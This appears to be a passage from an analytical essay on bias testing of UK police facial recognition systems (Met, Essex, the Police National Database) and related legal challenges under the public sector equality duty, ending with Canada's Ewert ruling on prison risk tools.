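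The software found Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. A gap that large would arise by chance in 5.1% of tests, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so Mansfield counted the system as equitable. It makes little sense to draw opposite conclusions from 5.1% and 4.9%. But one of the six groups will always score lowest, and comparing that group with the rest makes the gap look more remarkable than it is.

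### Seven people with false matches

Pete Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Southampton, objected that the finding of no bias at 0.60 rests on only seven false matches. It actually rests on 12 false matches involving seven people (or ten involving six people before the team loosened the settings). This hardly weakens his objection, because a second error on the same face adds little evidence about a group. As part of its reply, the Met has moved to 0.64, where the test produced no false matches.

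Some simple arithmetic, which does not come from Mansfield, Fussey or the Met, helps to weigh the two positions. It is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, because anyone doing it now already knows the results and can pick out the most striking pattern.

None of the seven people mismatched was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. If the software were equally likely to mismatch everyone, the chance of this would be 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5%. This seems the better figure to use, because people suspected long before the test that these programs work best on white faces. Without that suspicion, the absence of Asian or Black people would have been just as striking, and the relevant figure would be the chance that at least one of the three groups was missing, which is about 22%.

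The results at lower thresholds matter more. At 0.58, 15 people had false matches and again none was white, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests. The bias probably persists at 0.60, but the errors become too rare to measure it. Mansfield wrote that the difference between groups does not affect equitability if the chance of a false alert is very low. That is defensible as a claim about how rare the errors are, but it does not show that the software treats everyone alike.

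The true error rate at 0.64 could be above zero even though the test found no errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

For all 4,000 passes, the limit of 3/*n* is 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300. For the roughly 1,160 passes made by Black volunteers, it is 0.26%, or about 1 in 390. These limits are for the list of 178,000. With a list of 10,000, they fall to about 1 in 24,000 for everyone and 1 in 6,900 for Black people.

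One person's ten passes are not independent trials, because someone who resembles a face on the list will resemble it all day. At 0.62, the only two false matches came from the same volunteer. If a person prone to false matches triggered one every time, the sample size would be 111 Black people, not 1,160 passes, and the limit would be 2.7%. Even with a list of 10,000, that is about 1 in 660, worse than the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000. This assumption is extreme, because at 0.60 most people who triggered false matches did so on only one or two of their ten passes. The real limit is probably much closer to 1 in 6,900.

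The Met's move to a higher threshold was therefore sensible, because it makes false alerts rarer for everyone. But it also means the software finds fewer of the people on the watchlist. With the same detection settings, it found 85% of listed people at a threshold of 0.60 and 79% at 0.64.

### The Police National Database

Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) had even better results in Mansfield's study. NeoFace ranked the right person first in every search, for every demographic group, so he judged it equitable. But everyone searched for had a photograph in the database. If the person is not in the database and the police set no minimum similarity score, the software still returns a list of the most similar faces, all belonging to other people.

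The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, which British forces share. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches, and by that measure it would have looked as fair as NeoFace. To measure false matches, the laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose faces were not among the 180,000 stored images, and counted how often the software offered a match above each threshold.

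| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was over 100 times higher for Black people than for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white volunteers' rate of 0.04% represents about one search, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At the highest threshold, the software made no false matches, but it was less likely to find Black people (87%) than white people (91%) or Asian people (98%).

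A false match in a retrospective search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

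The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would wrongly come top of the results if the faces searched for matched the mix of people whom police arrest. White men were 69% of the total in the arrest figures it used, but would be 29% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men were 7% of the arrest total but would be 27% of the wrong candidates, and Black women were 1% but would be 9%. The laboratory comments that the mix of faces searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias, but in this example the bias matters a great deal.

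According to documents reported by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in December 2025, police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software was biased, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. At that threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025, when the Home Office acknowledged it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* also records the acknowledgement.

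Those two percentages do not separate correct leads from wrong ones. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses about seven correct matches in every 100 and removes all the false ones. Real searches often start from poor CCTV images, which tend to score lower even when the match is right, so forces may also have lost many correct leads. Somebody needed to check a sample of the lost leads to find out how many were correct. Without that figure, it is hard to see how the police could have weighed the disparity rigorously enough for the PSED.

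The replacement software did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software that the Home Office will use in its new Strategic Facial Matching service. Every correct match scored 3,981 or more and every wrong one 3,051 or less, so any threshold in between gave perfect results for every group. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the variation between groups was not significant. At 7,727, the software found 97% of Asian people, 95% of white people and 92.5% of Black people, a significant difference.

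A perfect score in 3,914 searches is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.08% by the 3/*n* rule, even if every search is independent. The national collection holds many millions of photographs. For nine million, or 50 times the test list, the same limit scaled in proportion would be about 4%. The test photographs were also in focus and well framed. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting, so the safe range might be narrower in real use or disappear.

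### Essex and two tests that disagreed

Essex Police began using LFR regularly in August 2024, with Corsight software bought through a firm called Digital Barriers. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's document on its equality duty, says that no national testing standard existed, so the force asked the supplier for independent evidence. The supplier provided results from two American government tests in 2022.

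In one test, NIST measured how often the software wrongly matched pairs of photographs. The rate was 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women. Jennings presents this gap of 6 in 10,000 as the smallest of any software tested at the time, but the rate for Black women was still more than twice the rate for white women. NIST had also set the threshold so that about one in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people matched. If each comparison carried that risk, someone who was not on a watchlist of 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of setting off an alert. Essex would have to use a much stricter threshold on the street, and the gap between groups might be quite different at that threshold.

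The force ran its own test in July 2024, sending officers of various ages and ethnicities past the cameras. It saw no false positives at a threshold of 45 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100, and chose 55 to be cautious. Biometric Update reports that an earlier impact assessment had committed the force to a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from Mansfield's test of NeoFace. Scores from different companies' software are not comparable, so that figure did not apply to Corsight's.

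Essex then commissioned Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge to test the system in use. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It found men more often than women. It also found about ten more of every 100 Black people on the watchlist than of every 100 white people, a statistically significant difference. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing these cameras was more likely to be identified if Black.

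The system made very few false matches, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors. Wilding and Booth quote the researchers' view that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Chance would produce at least four out of six about 4% of the time. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a public summary of the research, nevertheless says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

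The other study was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory replayed the 2022 footage from London and Cardiff through Corsight's software, with a list of 180,000 images, and did not visit Essex. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the volunteers. The rate was highest for Black men (94%) and lowest for white men (86%), but the differences between groups were not significant.

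At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts, on one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. Judging by the group rates, the woman probably set off five of them. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts on ten people, none of them white, and the variation between groups was significant.

The laboratory had reworded its definition of "equitable" so that any statistically significant variation had to be inconsequential for the people affected. A variation that is not statistically significant still passes, so the old weakness remains. But this time the laboratory applied a numerical limit, the College of Policing's 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), to the worst-affected group instead of to everyone together, which is an improvement. At a threshold of 50, Black women's estimated rate was 0.27% with a list of 18,000, which fails, and 0.027% with a list of 1,800, which passes.

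Both studies found that the software recognised Black men best, so their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. The laboratory measured a gap of about three percentage points between Black and white people, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +7. The Cambridge estimate of about ten points also has a margin of error, so the same modest gap could have produced a statistically significant result in one study and not in the other.

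The difference between 50.7% and 89% is much harder to explain by chance. The laboratory used footage from other forces' cameras, so it tested Corsight's algorithm but not Essex's vans, camera positions or lighting. The laboratory's figures also varied between 84% and 93% from day to day. A deployment in Southend in October 2024 also suggests that Essex's set-up missed many people. According to Jennings, the system gave five alerts that day, one of them false. When staff replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, the system picked out four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. If those matches were right, the system had originally found four wanted people and missed at least four.

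This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. An independent ethics committee that advises public services in Essex discussed the conflict in November 2025. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record its advice that the force should ignore neither study and should bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Essex Police has since said that conditions affect performance, but has not published an agreed explanation. The Chelmsford test is more relevant to a force deciding whether its own cameras are fair, while the laboratory test's larger sample makes it better for comparing different companies' software.

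Essex Police had already paused its use of the cameras on 26 August 2025, though accounts of the reason differ slightly. Jennings says that the pause followed three false alerts in nine days, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge findings. The force's public summary gives only the Cambridge findings as the reason. Corsight changed its algorithm in response to the Cambridge study and told the force that it had reduced the disparity. If Corsight made the change after the laboratory's test, Essex is now using software that neither study tested.

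The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would find more wanted people. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who said that lowering it to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alerts, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% must refer to the list of 180,000 images, because with 18,000 images the total false positive rate at a threshold of 50 is only about 0.05%. Essex's lists hold about 2,000 people, so the increase there would be about one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces, which is a much better trade-off. The gap between groups in false alerts would probably widen, so there is still a case for 55, but the 0.23% figure overstates the increase in false alerts for Essex about ninetyfold.

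The force kept 55 and resumed live facial recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figure of no false matches among 353,000 faces. The force also reviewed its earlier alerts and arrests and found no disparity. But Essex Police says it does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so this review has much the same gap as PC Edgell's statistics in *Bridges*.

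On its website, Essex Police attributes all four of its false alerts before the pause to poor-quality images, but Jennings describes two of them differently. One came from an image of reasonable quality, and the other from a large image file showing a missing child from the side. The software matched the child to a stranger with a score of 75, while no false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61.

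## Later challenges to facial recognition and other government algorithms in Britain

No British court has yet decided whether tests like those in London, Cardiff and Chelmsford satisfy the public sector equality duty (PSED). One claimant in a 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police (the Met) was a Black man whom officers had stopped after a false match. His lawyers did not rely on the PSED, although the case seemed suited to it, so the judges did not have to consider whether the force had tested its software properly. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, British courts had gone more than five years since *Bridges* without discussing AI in public decision-making.

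### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition (LFR) cameras near London Bridge station misidentified Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, as his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a passport photograph on his phone. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*.

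The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the Met's software confused volunteers with strangers, so its results are little guide to how often the software confuses brothers or other close relatives. The stop also supports the Court of Appeal's doubts in *Bridges* about human checks, because the encounter continued even though the officers suspected the software was wrong.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, applied for judicial review in May 2024. The Met was already reviewing its policy and replaced it that September. In December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy, so no court decided whether the stop was lawful. The claimants then challenged the new policy.

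### Why the judges upheld the policy

Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed a challenge to the police's policy on live facial recognition (LFR). The claimants argued that the policy allowed the police to interfere with private life in a way that was not "in accordance with the law", and to restrict free expression and assembly in a way that was not "prescribed by law". A policy meets both requirements if people can foresee how officials will use it and it does not leave decisions to an officer's whim. The claimants did not raise the separate question of proportionality, which concerns whether LFR does more harm than good.

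South Wales Police had failed this test in 2020 because its officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Met's new policy allows LFR at hotspots for crime or missing people, at certain events and infrastructure sites that need protection, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone on a watchlist will be. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the level of crime, or its growth, is in the top quarter for the local police district. The policy also lists who may go on each kind of watchlist, and an authorising officer must refuse any deployment that would be disproportionate. The judges thought these rules were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They found it telling that the claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, had not suggested any safeguard that was missing (paragraph 192).

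Squires did argue that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk (paragraph 210). In a post for the media law blog Inforrm, the law lecturer William Page calls this a missed opportunity, given the PSED. The lawyers may have left the duty out because the Met, unlike South Wales Police in 2020, had commissioned an independent test of its software for bias. A PSED claim would have required them to show that the test was not good enough, and *Bridges* is little help with that.

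Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal by the end of April (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

### Accuracy figures that nobody challenged

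The judgment briefly describes the Met's testing without endorsing it. The judges repeated the National Physical Laboratory's estimate that one in 6,000 passers-by would set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.60. They also repeated a statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's witness, that the study had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody referred them to the text of the study, disputed Chiswick's description or produced evidence against it (paragraph 137).

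Her description is right for the thresholds the Met has used, which have always been 0.60 or higher. But a claimant relying on the PSED would have told the court that the disparity at 0.56 was significant, and that the finding at 0.60 depended on few people.

The Met's operational figures look better than the test results. From January to early September 2024, it counted one false alert for every 33,435 faces. Its watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, so false alerts were less than a fifth as common as the test implied. The Met raised its threshold in July 2024, which explains part of the difference. Its counting method may explain some of the rest, because the cameras may count one person's face several times and the force records an alert as false only if somebody discovers the error.

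Between January and 10 October 2025, with the threshold at 0.64, the Metropolitan Police recorded 12 false alerts, and officers did not approach anyone in four of them. The judges did not record the race of the people involved or of the crowds that walked past, although that information would have mattered under the public sector equality duty.

### The refused expert reports

The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, first estimated that the policy opened 85% of the Met's area to the cameras, counting everywhere that was in a crime hotspot or close enough to be an access route. Chiswick objected that he had included houses, back gardens and the River Thames. Her team calculated that the parts of hotspots where the police could actually place cameras covered 7.6% of London. Utley then counted only roads and paths, and got 62%. The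 two sides seem to have divided by different totals, the Met by the whole area of London and Utley by the area of its roads.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports, so they did not need to choose between these figures. Court rules allow expert evidence only where it is reasonably required to resolve the case, and a judicial review decides only points of public law. The judges saw "no inherent link between the area covered by a policy and its lawfulness" (paragraph 177). Utley had also examined only one part of the policy. The claimants used his work to argue that the police could choose almost any busy place, but their solicitors had never asked him to study how busy the places were.

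This was a little harsh on one point, because the legal test is whether the scope of a discretion depends "in practice" on the people who apply it, and a map of where the rules permit cameras seems to be some evidence of that. The judges answered that a broad rule need not be arbitrary, and that other parts of the policy narrowed the choice.

They also refused to admit two of Carlo's witness statements, which were mostly opinion, and Chiswick's final statement, which replied to material they had excluded. They said lawyers have a duty to advise clients against filing irrelevant evidence.

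The ruling means that an expert who gives technical evidence about AI in a judicial review has to address a legal question that the claim raises. In this case, even a rigorous study showing that the Met's software misidentified Black people more often than white people would probably have been inadmissible, because no ground of the claim depended on it. In *Bridges*, Anil Jain's evidence helped the claimant because the PSED ground was about what the police should have found out. Experts who identify a gap in a public body's inquiries, such as a missing count of the people who walked past, therefore have a better chance of having their evidence admitted than those who offer a rival estimate.

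The rule also favours the public body, because its own specialists can give evidence as ordinary witnesses about what they did and why. The judges relied on Chiswick's evidence about the findings of the laboratory's study and the relation between crime and crowds. A claimant who cannot call an expert will struggle to answer such evidence.

### What the regulators have done

The Equality and Human Rights Commission announced in August 2025 that it considered the Met's policy incompatible with human rights law. It added that Black men were setting off more alerts than their share of London's population would suggest. Like PC Edgell's statistics in *Bridges*, that comparison cannot show whether the software is biased, but it may raise questions about whom the police look for and where. The Commission intervened in Thompson's case and argued that LFR had become more intrusive since *Bridges*,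 but the judges were not persuaded that the technology had changed significantly. The Commission can also act without a claimant, by formally assessing whether a public body is complying with the PSED and issuing a notice requiring it to do so.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in the Police National Database's search software about 14 months after police leaders did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

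The ICO has since audited five forces, including Leicestershire, for its retrospective searches, and Essex, which had already paused its live cameras, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the auditors found compliance inconsistent, though better for live than for retrospective searches. The ICO recommended that forces check that their systems are accurate and take steps to reduce the risk of bias, but it did not order anyone to run a test. The judges in *Bridges* had left open whether a data protection assessment must cover bias, but the regulator evidently expects forces to deal with it. Several of its other concerns were about management, such as record keeping, training and senior oversight.

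The police inspectorate looked at what officers do with the results of retrospective searches. The government had asked for the inspection after the bias in the database software became public. At the time, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of cognitec facevacs dbscan id v55*, the police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public from the bias, and the National Police Chiefs' Council had updated its assessments under the PSED.

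The inspectors' report of November 2026 casts doubt on that confidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of it. Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, which they must corroborate before acting, and some made too few further enquiries. In a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software. Users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

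These searches affect far more people than the live cameras do. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using LFR in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science research office, while forces across the UK search the national database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. Neither the police nor the inspectors seem to have published how many of the software's mistakes officers catch.

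### The planned statute

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the government announced a new law. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promised to make clear that any technology used by law enforcement must be "rigorously and independently tested" against bias or discrimination by age, gender or race. An independent watchdog will advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using a system. The government will consult the watchdog when writing a legally binding code of practice. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

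An explicit duty would improve on the PSED in some ways. A force could no longer argue that it had no reason to suspect its software, and a supplier's assurances would not count as independent testing. The duty would also cover age, which *Bridges* did not deal with, and the watchdog could act before anyone sued.

But the announcement contains no standard for the tests. The government has not answered the questions about sample size, acceptable differences and new versions that *Bridges* left open, or said whether forces must publish the results. The code may settle these points, but if it does not, a force could comply by commissioning a test too small to reveal problems.

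The Home Office describes its new algorithm for retrospective searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". If this is the Idemia software that the National Physical Laboratory tested, the claim holds only for clear photographs and a certain range of thresholds.

The statute may limit where the police can use live facial recognition more strictly than the courts have. The government says officers should use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Bridges's lawyers asked for a similar but tighter restriction, but the judges did not think the law required it.

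### Sorting visa applications

The new law will cover biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, so it is unlikely to help people whom the government sorts by other kinds of data. They can still rely on the PSED. From 2015 the Home Office used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and officials examined red applications more closely. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, arguing that it discriminated by race and that its results were self-reinforcing.

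Suppose one in ten applicants from each of two countries is ineligible, and the tool rates applicants from the first country red and those from the second green. Officials examine red-rated applications more closely, so they catch nine in ten of the ineligible applicants from the first country but only half of those from the second. They therefore refuse 9% of applicants from the first country and 5% from the second. Anyone who checks the tool against these refusals will conclude that it works, although applicants from both countries are equally likely to be ineligible. To validate the tool, the Home Office would have to examine a random sample of applications equally closely, whatever their rating.

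The Home Office does not seem to have released a test of this kind. In August 2020, shortly before the Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, it agreed to stop using the tool, redesign the process and carry out equality and data protection assessments. It did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The claimants could have faced difficulties at trial because the *Equality Act 2010* lets ministers authorise some discrimination by nationality in immigration decisions. The Act also narrows the PSED in those decisions, so officials need not consider advancing equality of opportunity between nationalities or ethnic groups, though they must still consider the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination.

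### Welfare fraud models

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested its software for bias but published little of what it found. The software uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP completed an internal fairness analysis in February 2024 and released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom of information request. The analysis, which the Guardian reported on in December 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP removed details that it thought might help fraudsters, including which groups fared worse.

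A welfare department handles so many claims that even a trivial difference may be statistically significant. The size of the disparity matters more, but outsiders could not see it.

The DWP had not analysed race, sex, religion or several other characteristics that the PSED covers. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, said this was difficult partly because claimants need not answer questions about their background. The police lacked similar data and recruited volunteers. The DWP could survey a sample of the claimants its model had scored. It could also investigate some claims at random, since otherwise it learns little about the fraud the model misses.

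The department defended the model partly by saying that a person always makes the final decision. The Court of Appeal gave good reasons in *Bridges* why such a check does not satisfy the public sector equality duty (PSED). A claimant may also have to wait for money while an official investigates.

A model that does well in a pilot may do worse in use. In June 2024 the Guardian published figures that Big Brother Watch had obtained about another DWP system, which selects housing benefit claims for review. Nearly two thirds of the claims it flagged in a pilot were wrong, but only about a third of those it flagged in later use were.

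### Why few claims reach judgment

People affected by an algorithm often do not know that it exists, let alone how its owner tested it. A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, but the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis took ten months to become public. A claimant who is out of time can argue that the public sector equality duty is a continuing one, but this adds a dispute before the case itself begins.

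A public body with a weak case can also withdraw the tool or rewrite the policy, after which a court will usually see no point in ruling. The Home Office withdrew its visa tool, and the Met replaced its LFR policy and paid Thompson. Both outcomes helped the claimants, but neither set a precedent on testing. The cases that reach judgment are therefore likely to be those that public bodies expect to win.

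Even then, a judge must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same had the public body acted lawfully. The Met made this argument as a fallback against Thompson and Carlo, but the judges did not need to decide it. The argument should be harder to make in a PSED case about missing tests, because a body that never tested its software can hardly be sure what the results would have been.

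## Court rulings on whether a test or score had been validated

Courts in Canada and the United States, unlike British courts, have examined the quality of the evidence behind a score. The cases involved psychological checklists, paper tests and budget formulas. Most of these tools are simpler than facial recognition, but a score that a psychologist adds up by hand can fail in the same ways as one produced by a neural network.

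### Ewert and the prison risk scores

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, assessed him with psychological tools that score an offender's psychopathy or risk of reoffending. He challenged five of them, including the Static-99, which estimates the probability of further sexual and violent crime. Psychologists had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Staff considered scores from some of the tools when setting his security level, refusing him escorted leave and deciding whether to recommend parole.

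In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the Corrections and Conditional Release Act by relying on risk assessment tools without finding out whether they worked for Indigenous people. Section 24(1) of the Act requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about offenders "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible".

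The government argued that this was a duty to keep good records, so the service had complied if it wrote down the right score. It also argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. The majority rejected both arguments. Parliament had written "any information", and a statement that someone is likely to reoffend is information about that person. Such a score could be called accurate if it predicts strongly (paragraph 43). The government had also defended the tools as objective and scientifically testable, and the judges thought this gave more reason to require the service to check them.

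The two dissenting judges agreed with the government that the duty covers only record-keeping. They thought a prisoner who objects to how the service makes a decision should file a grievance and then seek judicial review. The next subsection gives their reading some support, because it lets prisoners correct errors in their files. But under that reading, the service could comply by accurately recording a score even if the score was meaningless.

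### Why unanswered doubts were enough

The experts disagreed about whether the tools were biased. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought it more likely than not that cultural differences affected the scores. He could not say how much, and accepted that the bias might be small enough to tolerate. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid for Indigenous offenders. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2015), the Federal Court trial judge preferred Hart's evidence. An appeal court reversed the judgment because Ewert had not shown that the tools gave false results or were likely to.

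The Supreme Court held that he did not have to, because the issue was whether the service had taken all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, not whether the information was in fact inaccurate (paragraph 47). In practice, a claimant may need to show that the service had some reason to doubt the information. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to "reasonable steps" in *Bridges* two years later.

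Ewert easily showed a reason to doubt the tools. He first complained in April 2000. The service admitted it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance because it was reviewing its tools. Federal judges then dismissed his first court case as premature, partly because of that review. When a later case came to trial ten years later, there was no evidence that the service had finished the research.

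The inaction was also hard to defend because the service knew how to study such tools. It had studied some of its others and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners as a result. Researchers in other countries had also tested at least some of the disputed tools on cultural minorities, and the trial judge found that a Canadian study would have been challenging but feasible. Section 24(1) requires only reasonable steps, but the service had taken none.

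Under this reasoning, a prisoner's written complaint about an organisation's software can help to show that the organisation knew of the problem, even though the prisoner cannot run a validation study. If the organisation replies that a review is under way, it has acknowledged in writing that the question deserved examination.

### The constitutional claims

Ewert also brought claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but they failed. Under section 7, which protects liberty and security of the person, he argued that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary. He therefore had to show that their use had no rational connection with the aim of predicting risk. Hart's evidence did not show this, because a biased tool may still have some predictive value. Ewert's claim under section 15, the right to equality, failed because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated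 the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed, or led to harsher treatment for that reason.

Because the research was missing, he won the statutory claim, which rested on a duty about process, but lost the equality claim, which rested on one about outcomes.

### What the service had to do

The majority said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had at least to research whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them on Indigenous prisoners, or qualify or modify how it used them (paragraph 67). The judges did not specify a sample size or an acceptable difference in accuracy. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a summary for the public, says that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. That is a little stronger than the judgment, which required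 research and let the consequences depend on the results.

Ewert received only a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The declaration did not overturn any decision about him, and the Supreme Court did not restore the trial judge's order against using the scores. Hill and Wolfe, who represented an Indigenous legal organisation in the case, argue that the ruling applies to all of the service's activities, not only its risk tools, because the duties come from legislation rather than the Charter.

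### The research since Ewert

Some of the research now exists. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. The study covers the Static-99R, which is a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, and the related Static-2002R. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each tool separated men who reoffended from men who did not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

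| Tool, followed up for ten years | Indigenous men | AUC | White men | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 375 | 0.66 | 848 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R | 101 | 0.61 | 416 | 0.72 |

The department concluded that there is enough evidence to use the Static-99R on Indigenous men but not the Static-2002R. The table alone cannot support such a sharp distinction. If about a fifth of the Indigenous men reoffended within ten years, which is plausible because 16% did within five, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.59 to 0.73 for the Static-99R and 0.47 to 0.75 for the Static-2002R. The department's second and better reason was that the Static-2002R overestimated how many Indigenous men would reoffend, while the Static-99R's estimates were about right. The department accepts that a larger sample could change its view of the Static-2002R. The study covered only men whom officials had already classed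 as high in risk or need, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

The Correctional Service of Canada has concentrated on its Custody Rating Scale, which helps to set a prisoner's first security level and was not one of Ewert's five tools. The service's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the scale has predictive validity for every group studied, including Indigenous men and women. An outside panel of academics guided the work. But a tool can predict usefully within each group and still treat the groups differently.

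The service's figures for its Criminal Risk Index, which scores men by their criminal history, are an example. In the lowest of five bands of scores, 12% of Indigenous men reoffended within three years, against 5% of other men. In the highest band, the rates were 42% and 35%. Reoffending rose with the score in both groups, but Indigenous men had a higher recorded rate than other men in the same band. By that measure the index underestimated Indigenous men's risk, whereas Ewert feared that the tools used on him overestimated his. The Supreme Court had warned that an unvalidated tool could underestimate risk and endanger the public (paragraph 40). However, the figures do not show which group the index treats unfairly, because recorded reoffending also depends on how closely police and parole officers watch people.

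The service also commissioned Mark Olver and colleagues to review 91 studies of 22 risk tools. They found that most of the tools met at least the minimum statistical standard for Indigenous people, but most predicted less well for Indigenous people than for others. As of 2024 the service still used such tools and had no validated tool designed for Indigenous prisoners. It says it is developing guidance to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history.

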